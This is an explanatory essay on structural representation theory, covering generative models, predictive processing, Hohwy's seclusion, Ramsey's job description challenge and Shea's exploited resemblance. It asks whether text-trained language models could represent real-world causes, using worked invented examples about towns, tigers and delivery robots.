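# How a secluded generative model could represent the world through structural resemblance

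## Generative models, hidden causes and structural resemblance

Structural representation is a theory in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science about how a state inside a system can be about something outside it. According to the theory, an inner state represents part of the world roughly as a map represents a city, in that the arrangement of its parts matches the arrangement of things outside and the system relies on the match. Artiga (2026) lists ten versions of the view, the oldest from 1991, and quotes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who in 2018 saw an "emerging consensus" in its favour.

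The theory bears on a puzzle about systems that seem to represent things for which they have only indirect evidence. A brain gets information about its surroundings only through nerve impulses from the eyes, ears, skin and the rest of the body, yet people perceive dogs and staircases. A large language model can answer questions about the distance between two cities that it has encountered only in text.

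### Inferring causes from evidence

One way a system could do this is by containing a generative model, which is an internal model of how hidden causes produce data. The system can run this model to predict or produce such data. A hidden cause is a state of the world that produces the evidence a system receives but is not part of that evidence.

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, use the example of a sound made by either a dog or a sheep. The listener's ears register only the sound, so the animal is the hidden cause. A generative model of this situation combines a prior, which is the probability of each animal before any sound is heard, with a likelihood, which is the probability of a given sound if a particular animal is present. Suppose that sheep are more common, with a prior of 0.6 for a sheep and 0.4 for a dog (these numbers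 and those that follow are invented). A dog makes a bark-like sound with probability 0.5, and a sheep does so with probability 0.05. The model can be run forwards, from cause to data, to predict what the listener will hear if a dog is present.

Perception has to work in the opposite direction, inferring causes from data, which can be done with Bayes' theorem. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the dog and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the sheep. After one bark, the probability that the cause is the dog is therefore 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03), or about 0.87, up from 0.4. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) describes perception as inverting a generative model in this way. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's neural network, which that paper sets out, neural activity encodes an estimate of the hidden causes, and the strengths of the top-down connections encode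 how those causes produce input.

Inference of this kind is necessary because causes and signals do not correspond one to one. In *Predictive coding and representationalism*, the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski (2015) gives the example of a tiger and a plush toy that looks like one. Both can produce much the same pattern on the retina, while a single tiger produces very different patterns in different light. To identify the right cause, a system needs some information about how tigers and toys tend to behave and how often each appears.

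Predictive processing is the theory that brains perceive and act by minimizing prediction error with a generative model. Prediction error is the mismatch between the input the model predicts and the input it receives. In the barking example, a good hypothesis makes the actual sound probable, so a hypothesis with a high likelihood has a small prediction error.

Kiefer and Hohwy also show how the error drives learning. Suppose the system expects the barking to come from a direction of 10 degrees, but the ears indicate 16, an error of 6. How far the estimate should move depends on precision, a measure of reliability (the inverse of variance). If the prior has precision 1 and the input precision 2, the error gets a weight of 2 / (1 + 2), so the estimate moves two thirds of the way, to 14. The new estimate is more reliable, with precision 3, so the next error gets a weight of only 2 / (3 + 2).

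This works until the dog moves. By then the system gives its old estimate too much weight and treats real changes as noise. Kiefer and Hohwy's remedy is a model with more levels, which also represents slower causes acting on the faster ones, such as the dog's master, who takes it for a walk at certain times. When the master is around, the system can give errors more weight. A system that predicts barks well therefore ends up with a model of dogs, masters and how they affect each other.

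An organism can reduce prediction error by changing its hypothesis, which is called perceptual inference, or by acting so that the input comes to match the prediction, which is called active inference. (Some authors use "active inference" for perception and action together.) Someone who suspects a tiger behind the bush can walk round and look, and someone who expects to stay in safe surroundings can make the expectation true by running away. The theory holds that the brain predicts the bodily sensations of a movement and that reflexes then produce the movement.

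### What seclusion means

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues in *The self-evidencing brain* that a predictive brain is secluded, meaning that it has access to the world only through the evidence that arrives at its boundary.

Hohwy's argument starts with an example. You find a footprint in the snow outside your window and conclude that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. This reasoning is fine until someone suggests that hoaxers made the print. You cannot answer that doubt by appealing to the burglar, because the print is your only evidence for him. You would need independent evidence, which you could perhaps find in the garden. A brain cannot find independent evidence for its sensory input as a whole, because anything further it found out would be more sensory input. Hohwy calls the resulting line between the evidence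 and its causes an evidentiary boundary. He accepts the skeptical consequence that a brain cannot rule out that a scientist is feeding it false signals.

A model that is secluded in this sense can still be under constant influence from outside. Hohwy denies "total, hermetic insulation", because a model with no connection to the world would have no errors to correct. The brain cannot compare its estimate of the dog's position with the dog's actual position, but it can compare the input it predicts with the input it receives, which depends on the dog. In Hohwy's view, adding levels or speeding up processing improves the model but leaves the system as secluded as a crude one. Hohwy maintains this position in *The self-evidencing agent* (MIT Press, 2026), where he combines "inescapable causal embedding" with "profound epistemic solitude".

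Other philosophers who like predictive processing resist the gloomy reading. Andy Clark, whom Hohwy quotes at length, maintains that we perceive the world itself, by means of inference. The blog post *The Markov Blanketed Mind* disputes where Hohwy puts the boundary of the mind. A Markov blanket is a statistical partition in which outside states affect inside states only through sensory states, and inside states affect outside states only through active states. The post accepts that this partition can mark the boundary of a mind but denies that the boundary must be around the brain.

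The puzzle about representation remains wherever the boundary lies and whether or not perception counts as "direct", because a model can get the hidden causes right only through its input.

The input carries a good deal of information, though. Kiefer and Hohwy point to artificial networks that learn from unlabelled images. In pictures of natural scenes, pixels line up as edges far more often than they scatter randomly. Certain edges tend to occur together and form shapes, and certain shapes form objects. In a network with several layers, each layer can learn one set of correlations and pass it to the next as data. In some experiments, this has produced units that respond to whole objects. The dependencies among the network's states then mirror, to some extent, those among things in the scenes.

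### Vehicle, target and content

Before defining "mirror", we need to distinguish a representation's vehicle, target and content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing. The target is the thing or domain the representation is about and is measured against. The content is how the representation portrays its target, which can be accurate or inaccurate.

The vehicle of an old street plan is a sheet of paper with ink on it, and its target is the town. Part of its content is that a bridge crosses the river by the church. If a flood has since carried off the bridge, that content is inaccurate, but the plan is still a plan of that town, so it counts as wrong about the town and not as right about some other place. In a brain, the candidate vehicles are patterns of neural activity and the connections between neurons. A theory of representation must explain what their targets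 are and what content, if any, they have.

The structural theory's answer begins with resemblance. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, gave the definition that Gładziejewski adopts. Take two systems. One consists of a set of objects V with a set of relations R among them, and the other of a set of objects O with a set of relations Q. The first structurally resembles the second if there are two pairings:

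- f, which pairs at least some objects in V one-to-one with objects in O;
- g, which pairs at least some relations in R one-to-one with relations in Q;

and if, whenever a paired relation r holds between paired objects a and b, the relation g(r) holds between f(a) and f(b). The same goes for relations among three or more objects.

O'Brien and Opie's definition doesn't require the two systems to share any property beyond the pattern. The ink on a map, for example, need not be wet to stand for a river. Because the definition says "at least some", it is also less strict than the mathematical notions of homomorphism and isomorphism. A homomorphism pairs every object in V with something in O and preserves every relation defined on V, and an isomorphism matches the two systems completely. Gładziejewski counts the looser requirement as an advantage, since a useful map omits and distorts a great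 deal, and a useful model in a brain presumably does too.

### Three towns and three inner states

A small example shows how the definition works. Three towns, Aston, Burley and Colby, lie at the corners of a triangle. A system has three inner states, a, b and c, which for simplicity are activity levels of 2, 5 and 14. We pair a with Aston, b with Burley and c with Colby.

| Pair of towns | Distance | Pair of states | Difference |
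|---|---|---|---|
| Aston and Burley | 10 km | a and b | 3 |
| Burley and Colby | 25 km | b and c | 9 |
| Aston and Colby | 30 km | a and c | 12 |

We can match the relation "differ less than" among the states with the relation "are closer together than" among the towns. States a and b differ less than b and c do, and Aston and Burley are closer together than Burley and Colby. The other comparisons also match. The differences between the states have the same order as the distances between the towns, so the three states structurally resemble the three towns.

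They do so only in part. The largest difference is four times the smallest, while the longest road is three times the shortest. The differences 3 and 9 add up to 12, as they must for points on a single line, but the route from Aston to Colby through Burley is 35 km and the direct route is 30 km. Someone could use the states to work out which town is nearer, but not how far away it is.

The example also exposes a weakness in relying on resemblance alone. If c changes from 14 to 3, the resemblance disappears under the old pairing, because a and c, which stand for the two towns farthest apart, are now the closest states. But it returns if c is paired with Burley and b with Colby. Any three numbers with unequal differences will match any three towns with unequal distances under some pairing. Because "mappings are cheap", as Frances Egan remarks in *How to think about mental content*, defenders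 of the theory demand more than resemblance before they call something a representation.

The relations that matter in a generative model are usually dependencies between variables rather than distances. Gładziejewski proposes that the model's variables depend on one another, and on the sensory input, in a pattern that resembles how causes in the world affect one another and the senses. He argues that such a model represents the world because it also meets other conditions that ordinary maps meet.

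### Models trained on text

A text-trained model is a neural network whose training data, inputs and outputs are text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer updates a token's numbers using the tokens before it. Treating the numbers in a layer as coordinates makes each possible pattern of activity a point in an abstract space, called the layer's activation space. The final layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. In the main phase of training, the network processes enormous quantities of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, to make the token that actually followed more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave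 that token, which is about 0.5 if the probability was 0.6 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Developers then fine-tune the network on feedback. People or other models rate its answers, or a program checks them, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely.

Such a network resembles the predictive brain, but the parallel is easy to overstate. The network generates text, but how it was built doesn't settle whether it contains a generative model in the sense above, a model of the hidden causes behind the text, because its developers didn't assign any part of it to towns or dogs. Text does have hidden causes. A timetable lists the journey from Aston to Burley as ten minutes because its writer took account of where the towns are and how fast the trains run. Millions of such sentences carry traces of the geography, just as millions of images carry traces of objects. Training might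 therefore arrange the points for three town names in activation space so that the distances between them follow the same order as the distances on the ground.

If it did, the network would have a structure that resembles the towns and very likely also resembles patterns in how people write about them. Does structural resemblance, with whatever else the theory requires, make a secluded model a representation of the world beyond its boundary? If it does for a brain that reaches the world only through its senses, does it also do so for a network that reaches the world only through text, so that the three points are about Aston, Burley and Colby and not only about the words?

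## What an inner state must do to count as a representation

The three activity levels in the towns example match the layout of Aston, Burley and Colby, but they could do so without having any connection to the towns. A defender of structural representation therefore has to explain what function such states serve. In *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey (2007) made this demand of cognitive science as a whole. To meet his "job description challenge", a theory must show how the states it calls representations function as representations, for example by standing in for something outside the system. If they serve some other function instead, the theory is wrong to call them representations, even if the rest of it is right.

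Ramsey thinks the term "representation" has come to be applied too easily. He quotes the psychologist Herbert Roitblat, who defined a representation as any internal change caused by experience and saw little point in arguing about whether such things exist. Ramsey responds by imagining a scientist who announces a representational theory of disease in which the "representations" are viruses and bacteria. These do explain the illness, but not by representing anything. *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau, 2011), a review of Ramsey's book, quotes another of his examples, in which a biologist posits a "pump" that only absorbs a chemical. Such a thing is a sponge, and people who think it is a pump will expect it to move things around. Likewise, people who think a state is a representation will expect that it can misrepresent something.

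Ramsey doubts that a definition could settle such cases, because our ordinary concept of representation covers many loosely related things. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. This definition seems too broad. Digestion takes in a beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what the drinker has already eaten, so the beer would designate that food.

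Ramsey starts from something everyone agrees is a representation, such as a map or a fuel gauge, works out what it does for its users, and asks whether the inner state does something recognizably similar. He admits that the answer is partly a judgement call. Gładziejewski, who calls this the "compare-to-prototype" strategy, treats a close match as enough to meet the challenge but allows that there may be other ways to meet it. The match can't be perfect, because a map has a reader and there is no one inside the brain to read an inner state.

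### The frog's bug detectors

A popular candidate for an inner representation is a detector, an inner state that reliably responds to one kind of cause. Frogs, for example, have visual nerve cells that fire when a small dark object moves past, and this firing makes the frog snap its tongue at the object. Neuroscientists call these cells bug detectors, and it seems natural to say that a firing cell represents a bug.

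The position of a fuel gauge's needle depends on the level in the tank, much as the cell's firing depends on the bug. The needle represents the fuel level because a driver uses it to find out how much fuel is left and decide whether to stop for petrol. In the frog, the bug makes the cell fire and the firing makes the tongue shoot out, but nothing uses the firing to find out about the bug. Once we have described this chain of causes, adding that the cell "stands for" a bug does not help explain the snap. Ramsey concludes that the cell only passes causes along. A gun's firing pin does the same. The trigger moves the pin and the pin sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger.

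The philosopher Fred Dretske also required a detector to have the function of responding to its cause, for instance because natural selection preserved it for doing so. Ramsey replies that the firing pin has a history of this kind too, since gun makers put it there because it responds to the trigger. He also imagines planting a tree in his garden for its shade. The length of the shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he planted the tree because of that dependence, but he uses the shadow to keep cool, not to tell the time.

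Not everyone accepts the verdict. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, notes that Ramsey's target includes edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, which neuroscientists routinely describe as representing edges. Akagi agrees that a firing pin with representational content would be absurd, but does not fault neuroscientists for their description. The philosopher Nicholas Shea sees little reason to trust intuitions about what a frog's nerve cell represents. He asks which contents help explain the animal's success, and by that test a state that merely correlates with flies can count as a representation. Ramsey's examples do show that reliably responding to something is not enough to represent it, but they don't show that a detector could never represent anything.

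### Reasoning with a stand-in

You can use a map to work out the distance between two villages without measuring the ground. If they are 4 centimetres apart on the map and each centimetre stands for 5 kilometres, the villages are 20 kilometres apart. Chris Swoyer (1991) called this surrogative reasoning: drawing conclusions about a target by operating on a stand-in that shares its structure. It succeeds only if the relations on the map match those on the ground.

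To explain how a machine could do this without a reader, Ramsey adapts an account that Robert Cummins gave in 1989. On that account, an adding machine works because its physical states change in step with the sums. Ramsey also uses Cummins's later example of a car that gets round an S-shaped track without sensors. The car contains a card with an S-shaped slot. As the car moves, its wheels pull the card along, and a pin that follows the slot steers the car. The car turns left in the right place because the slot bends left at the corresponding point.

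Ramsey accepts structural representations because the idea of a stand-in helps explain how they work. We can't explain why the car stays on the track without mentioning that the slot matches the track, whereas we could explain the frog's snap by mentioning only what sets the cell off and what the cell sets off in turn. Ramsey also thinks that the task determines what a structure represents. A rat's inner model of a maze may match many other things, but it represents this maze because the rat is running through it.

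Morgan (2013) explains that Ramsey used the structural notion of representation against the view that cognition essentially involves representations. Ramsey argued that newer theories were displacing the classical theories that had posited structural representations. Gładziejewski claims that predictive processing, one of the newer theories, also posits them.

### Why resemblance alone is too cheap

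The slot in the card resembles the track, but so do many other things. The mathematician Max Newman identified the underlying problem in 1928, when he criticized Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the world. Newman argued that we can find any structure we like in any collection of things, provided the collection is the right size. According to Nespica's *Structural Realism's Underdetermination Problem and Reductive Structuralism's Solution*, this makes scientific discoveries trivial.

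Take a spoon, a candle and a button. Suppose that Aston lies north of Burley and Burley lies north of Colby, and pair the spoon with Aston, the candle with Burley and the button with Colby. The relation "north of" holds for three ordered pairs of towns: Aston and Burley, Burley and Colby, Aston and Colby. In logic, a relation can be any set of ordered pairs. So let R be the relation that holds for exactly these:

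- the spoon and the candle;
- the candle and the button;
- the spoon and the button.

Any three objects can be paired one-to-one with three towns, and we can define a relation R that holds between two objects exactly when the first one's town lies north of the second's. The objects then structurally resemble the towns, although the objects haven't changed. We can do the same for any other two-place relation among the towns. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object's pair with itself. Any set of these pairs is a relation, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations, enough to match every possible pattern among the towns. If we may choose any relation we like, then saying that some objects share the structure of the three towns means only that there are three objects.

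This problem is worse than the one with the activity levels, because we can now keep any pairing and build a relation to fit it. With the activity levels, we kept the relation "differ less than" and changed which level went with which town. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, points out when discussing theories of content that an isomorphism exists between any set of representations and any set of items of the same size. R seems contrived, but Shea thinks that a rule allowing only natural relations, such as distance or weight, would exclude too much and would still need a justification.

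Resemblance is also symmetric, so if X is isomorphic to Y, then Y is isomorphic to X. But Tonneau notes that a picture can represent a rabbit without the rabbit representing the picture. Some representations do not depend on resemblance. White smoke, for example, announces the election of a pope without resembling that event. Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, concludes that similarity and isomorphism are common means of scientific representation, but that representation does not consist in either.

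Ramsey's remedy is to require that the resemblance be used. Driftwood on an empty beach might happen to trace the way to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until a walker uses it as a map. Tonneau has a counterexample to this remedy too. He tries a bunch of keys in the door of his new apartment until one works. The key is isomorphic to the lock, and using it gets him in because of that isomorphism, yet the key doesn't represent the lock. Gładziejewski accepts the example, which is one reason he asks for more than a resemblance on which success depends.

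Tonneau himself draws a more drastic conclusion. He argues that to use a map as a map, you must already know something about distances and angles apart from the map. An animal that knows its surroundings only through inner structures could therefore never use those structures as representations. If Tonneau is right, no secluded system represents anything. But the argument assumes that using an inner representation is like reading a map. Ramsey and Shea want to replace the reader with a mechanism that works because the inner structure matches its target, and a mechanism doesn't need to know anything about the target. Tonneau replies that in such cases the isomorphism alone provides the explanation, so the word "representation" adds nothing.

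### Exploited resemblance

Shea's repair, which he set out in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), is to count only resemblances that the system uses, and which it must therefore be able to use. In 2018 he gave two conditions for a usable resemblance:

- Downstream processing, meaning whatever the inner states feed into, is systematically sensitive to the relation among those states.
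- The matching things and relation outside matter to the system, given the tasks it performs.

The system exploits the resemblance if, in addition, the resemblance helps to explain how the system succeeds at those tasks. (Shea looks to a history of selection or learning, among other things, to decide what counts as success.)

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells an example of Shea's that shows what the first condition excludes. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in colour. It may be possible to pair a person's neurons with nearby trees so that a redder neuron always goes with a taller tree. But because nothing in the brain responds to these colour differences, they don't represent anything, even though they match the differences in the trees' heights. If a surgeon could harmlessly dye the neurons,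 the person would behave exactly as before.

To illustrate the second condition, Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the differences between those patterns, but the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog catches food.

Both conditions hold in a small extension of the towns example. A delivery robot in Aston has to drive to the nearer of the other two towns. Its activity levels are 2 for Aston, 5 for Burley and 14 for Colby. A circuit subtracts Aston's level from each of the others and picks the town with the smaller difference. The differences are 3 and 12, so the robot drives the 10 kilometres to Burley. If Colby's level slips from 14 to 3, the differences become 3 and 1, and the robot drives 30 kilometres to Colby instead. Pairing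 the slipped level with Burley would restore the resemblance on paper, but the level would still send the robot to Colby. The way the robot uses its states therefore rules out the re-pairings that made resemblance so easy to find.

Shea's word "systematically" also matters. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could rank the calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is, and the ranking would match the order of the predators' heights. But a monkey that hears the leopard call responds to it without comparing it with the other calls. In Shea's view, the monkeys exploit only the correlation between each call and its predator, not any structure among the calls.

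The key may fail for a similar reason, since in an ordinary lock each cut lifts its own pin and nothing compares one cut with the next. But it would be odd for the answer to Tonneau to depend on how locks are designed, so Gładziejewski's reply, which adds further conditions, is safer. Even those conditions may not be enough, because Facchin (2021) argues in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing* that some detectors also meet them.

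### What an experiment has to settle

We can use arguments from firing pins and keys to show that some proposed conditions for representation are too weak and to formulate better ones, but not to determine whether a particular brain or network meets those conditions.

A second delivery robot could also contain the levels 2, 5 and 14, left over from an older design, but steer by a list whose entry for Aston is "go to Burley". Both robots make the same trip, and an engineer who opened them up would find the same resemblance in both, so she has to change something to tell them apart. If she lowers the third level from 14 to 3, the first robot drives to Colby and the second still drives to Burley.

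A further test is needed when the levels match more than one thing. Suppose bus fares between the towns rise with distance, so the levels match the fares as well as they match the roads. To find out which match explains the robot's success, the engineer needs to know the robot's job, and she needs cases in which the nearer town is more expensive to reach. Williams raises the same difficulty about text-trained models. A network's inner states may match the similarities among colours only because they match the way people use colour words, which in turn matches the colours.

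Experiments could in principle answer questions like these, but they would not settle the dispute with Tonneau, who could accept every measurement and still ask why anyone should call the levels a representation.

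## The argument that generative models work as maps

Gładziejewski thinks there is a good reason to call some inner structures representations, which is that they do for a brain what a map does for a traveller. In roughly the form that Facchin gives it in *Are generative models structural representations?*, his argument is:

1. A structure functions as a representation if it structurally resembles its target, guides a system's actions, can do so while detached from the target, and allows the system to detect errors in it.
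2. Generative models, as predictive processing describes them, meet all four conditions.
3. Therefore, generative models function as representations and meet Ramsey's challenge.

Premise 1 rests on ordinary maps, which have these features and which everyone accepts as representations. Premise 2 needs the most support. The conclusion applies to brains only if they minimize prediction error with generative models, which is a scientific question.

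### What a map does for its user

A tourist with a street map of an unfamiliar city relies on its resemblance to the streets when she chooses a route, but the match only has to be good enough for her purpose. An architect planning a housing estate needs far more detail, most of which would get in the tourist's way. The tourist can also use the map to prepare for a turning that she can't see yet. If the map is out of date, she can find out when she reaches a wall where it shows a street, without having to compare the map with the city from above.

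Gładziejewski requires all four features together because structures with only some of them are easy to find. Tonneau's key works because it resembles the lock, but it works only while it is in the lock. By contrast, the spring in a clockwork toy that turns left every ten seconds controls the toy's movements without any influence from the room, but nothing in the toy resembles the room.

People rely on maps for each of these things, so Gładziejewski has a reason to include all four features other than to block counterexamples. He claims only that the combination is immune to known counterexamples "until proven otherwise". A single clear case of something that has all four features but represents nothing would refute premise 1.

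### How a generative model resembles the world

To show what resembles what, Gładziejewski describes an imaginary creature whose model has just two levels. The lower one registers sensory input. The upper one contains hidden variables, which stand for causes such as tigers, and parameters, which fix how the variables depend on each other and how they affect the lower level. From the statistics of its input, the creature has to build something that produces the same input as the world does. Gładziejewski thinks that such a model resembles the world in three respects:

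- **Likelihoods.** Tigers tend to produce certain patterns of input, such as roars, sharp teeth and black stripes on orange. In the model, the tiger variable makes the same patterns probable at the sensory level.
- **Dynamics.** Tigers and people affect each other in fairly regular ways when they meet. The corresponding variables affect each other's values over time in a corresponding way.
- **Priors.** Some causes are more common than others. If the creature is much more likely to come across a tiger than a plush toy that looks like one, the model favours the tiger hypothesis before any input arrives.

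This fits O'Brien and Opie's definition, and Gładziejewski expects the model to include only what matters for the creature's actions. He leaves open how nerve cells encode the likelihoods, dynamics and priors. Facchin attacks the argument on this point, arguing that a network of variables is a mathematical object, not a physical vehicle.

### The tiger and the toy

Gładziejewski gives no figures for his tiger case, so these numbers are invented. On a forest path, nine out of ten tiger-shaped things are tigers and one is a plush toy. A tiger lies still 20% of the time. The toy stays still 90% of the time, and the wind moves it the other 10%. The creature sees a tiger-shaped thing lying still. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis and acts on the more probable one.

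| Model | Tiger | Toy | Probability of a tiger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.67 | Backs away |
| Wrong prior | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.18 | Hugs it |
| Wrong likelihood | 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.17 | Hugs it |

The creature with the wrong prior assumes toys are as common as tigers. The one with the wrong likelihood has the right prior but assumes tigers hardly ever lie still. Either mistake alone reverses the choice.

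A model with the wrong dynamics can harm a creature even when the creature picks the right hypothesis. Suppose a tiger has a 0.8 probability of attacking a creature that approaches it, but the creature's model puts the probability at 0.05. The creature correctly infers that it is facing a tiger, but approaches anyway because an attack seems unlikely under its model.

A sensible person wouldn't hug something that had a one in six chance of being a tiger. A creature that also considered the harm a mistake could do would back away in all three rows of the table. It could then manage with a less accurate model, but that model would still need to give tigers a realistic probability.

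### Guiding action

The creature acts by active inference, backing away from the tiger to fulfil its expectation of being safe. Gładziejewski compares this expectation to a cross on a map that marks where someone wants to go, not where she is. To get there, the creature still needs to know where it is starting from. So the success of its action depends on whether it has picked the right hypothesis, which depends on how well the model's likelihoods, dynamics and priors match the world.

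The dependence holds on average and not in every case. Suppose the creature hugs a tiger that is lying still, and that one tiger in ten sleeps through a hug while the other nine move. The toy hypothesis gives a probability of 0.99 that the thing will stay still. The tiger hypothesis gives 0.1. If we measure prediction error by the negative logarithm of the probability that the creature gave to what actually happened, the results are:

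| What the tiger does | Error under "toy" | Error under "tiger" |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps on (1 in 10) | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Moves (9 in 10) | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.1 | 0.3 |

The false hypothesis does better with a sleepy tiger but much worse over many hugs. The large errors also let the creature detect that something is wrong with its hypothesis or its model.

In the version of the theory Gładziejewski discusses, low prediction error matters as a means of keeping an organism out of states that are improbable for its kind and threaten its survival, such as starvation or serious injury. The resemblance meets Shea's demand for exploitation, at least in theory, because the organism's survival depends on the resemblance itself and not merely on having a model.

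### Working away from the target

A driver who follows a satellite navigator uses a map in what Gładziejewski calls a partially detached way. She changes lanes in response to the map rather than the junction, which is still out of sight. But she is in the city and corrects herself by what she sees through the windscreen. Someone who studies a map of Tokyo in a European flat is completely detached from the city. He can't navigate by the map there, but he can learn from it how far apart two districts of Tokyo are.

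If predictive processing is true, generative models are at least partially detached. They constantly predict what is about to happen, such as how a tiger's fur will feel. The organism acts on these predictions while sensory input corrects them.

Gładziejewski needs further evidence for complete detachment. Brain areas that normally serve perception and action also become active when people imagine things or use concepts. He suggests that the upper levels of the model might be running a simulation and sending predictions down to the lower ones, as they do in perception. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) draws much the same conclusion from the overlap between perception and imagery. We would expect this overlap if a generative model were running by itself, but also if the brain were replaying traces of past perceptions. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether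 imagined events follow the causal pattern that the model is supposed to contain, including in scenes the person has never seen.

Gładziejewski also points to two proposals from within predictive processing. One is that the brain encodes how its input would change if it performed actions it may never perform. If a glance is never made, it can't cause anything, so the brain can't be responding to its results when it encodes them. The other is that in REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams) the brain runs its model without correction from the senses and removes parameters it doesn't need. These proposals show how the theory could account for detached thought, but they are not independent evidence that it does.

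He calls this part of his case "more speculative" because predictive processing is a theory of perception and action. He rates the chance of complete detachment as "relatively high". Partial detachment might be enough for the argument, though, since the driver with the navigator is undoubtedly using a map.

### Why not a set of detectors?

Someone could accept this account of the creature's behaviour and still deny that its model works like a map. Hohwy holds that minimizing prediction error increases the mutual information between states of the brain and states of the world, making each easier to predict from the other. The tiger variable then correlates more and more reliably with tigers, much as the firing of the frog's cells does with bugs. Perhaps the model is just a large collection of detectors, which Ramsey would not count as representations.

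Gładziejewski replies that the correlation arises differently. A bug causes the frog's cell to fire, whereas a predictive brain generates its hypotheses itself, and the world's influence is "merely corrective". On a popular version of the theory, the signal travelling up from the senses carries only the size of the mismatch between prediction and input. The tiger variable correlates with tigers because the model as a whole predicts input well, and it does so because it resembles the world.

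The table of tiger hypotheses supports this up to a point. The same motionless shape leads to different hypotheses in creatures with different priors, so the input alone doesn't determine the response. But an engineer could get the same effect by giving a detector an adjustable threshold. A correction is also still a causal influence, since the creature would be hallucinating if tigers had no effect on which hypothesis it chose. The reply therefore depends on the claim of resemblance. The model differs from a set of detectors only if its variables depend on each other as things in the world do, and if the creature succeeds because of this.

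The philosophers Orlandi and Downey examine the parts of the theory one at a time and conclude that priors, predictions and so on are only detectors or biases. According to Facchin's *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, defenders such as Kiefer and Hohwy answer that the whole model is the representation. That seems fair, since we don't judge a map by what a single line on it does. But the defenders then have to show that the whole model resembles something.

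### Does minimizing prediction error force a match?

In a footnote, Gładziejewski reports a reviewer's suggestion that the resemblance follows mathematically from minimizing prediction error. Minimizing prediction error selects the models with the greatest evidence, which are those that assign the highest probability to the input. The reviewer suggests that because the world's causal structure produces the input, this process necessarily makes the model's structure match the world's.

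An invented case shows why this doesn't follow. A growl comes from a thicket on exactly those days when both a tiger and a deer are in it. Each animal is there on half the days, independently of the other and of the day before, so there is a growl on a quarter of days. One listener has a model with two hidden causes, each present half the time. Another has a model with a single cause, a "growler", present a quarter of the time. Both models give a growl the probability 1/4 every day. They therefore have the same evidence and the same prediction error, however long the listening goes on, but only the first has the structure of what happens in the thicket.

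Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) notes that causal models with hidden variables are not identifiable without further assumptions. *Position* (2026) makes a similar point about artificial networks, in which many sets of hidden variables can yield the same distribution of data.

*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) applies the idea to predictive processing itself. It treats the world and the model as two systems that move between hidden states and emit observations, and examines when an observer could not tell them apart. One definition of equivalence is too strict, and another is so loose that any two models satisfy it. Under the preferred definition, a state of belief about one system is equivalent to a state of belief about the other if both give the same probabilities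 for the next observation and, whatever action follows, both lead to states that are again equivalent. A model can meet this standard and still be far simpler than the world. The analysis covers perception with discrete probabilities, but not learning or the choice of actions.

Choosing models with greater evidence doesn't help much, because simplicity also raises a model's evidence. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) explains that minimizing free energy, which takes the place of prediction error in the general theory, leads to simple models. The proposal about dreaming relies on the same fact.

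A match becomes much more likely when the evidence is richer. If one of the listeners tethers a deer in the thicket, growls will come on half of all days, and only the model with two causes can predict this. *On Theoretical Identifiability* shows that, for hidden causes that are either present or absent, each one must directly affect at least three observed variables before the data can reveal the structure. Tigers meet this condition because they produce visible stripes, roars and footprints. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that if causal mechanisms vary enough between environments, then under certain assumptions one can recover the whole pattern of links among the hidden variables, though some variables may remain blended with their direct causes. An animal that moves about and interferes with things may get evidence of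 this quality, but whether it does is an empirical question, so the footnote should not say "necessarily".

### Models that fit the task better than the world

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, studied which models serve an agent best. They simulated a bacterium that senses only whether the concentration of a chemical rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It can run forward or tumble into a random new direction, and it has to learn how these actions change what it senses. While learning, agents acted at random, sought information, pursued only the goal of sensing a rise, or pursued both the goal and information, as active inference prescribes. The researchers produced 300 models for each strategy and length of training. Each agent then had 1,000 steps to reach the chemical's source from 400 units away.

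The agents that combined the two aims consistently finished close to the source and needed the least training. Yet their models were less accurate overall than those of agents that explored at random or only for information, because they had learned mostly about running up the gradient. Agents that pursued only the goal had the least accurate models and hardly improved with training, because a bad early model led them to take actions that never revealed its errors.

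This result counts against the idea that a good model copies the world, but not against Gładziejewski, who doesn't hold it. The successful models were selective in the way he expects, having learned most about what the task required. The experiment also doesn't show that learning can discover the right variables, because the researchers supplied them and the agents learned only the probabilities. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes the agent's aim as a "synchronization" of model and environment, but there too the two have the same mathematical form from the start.

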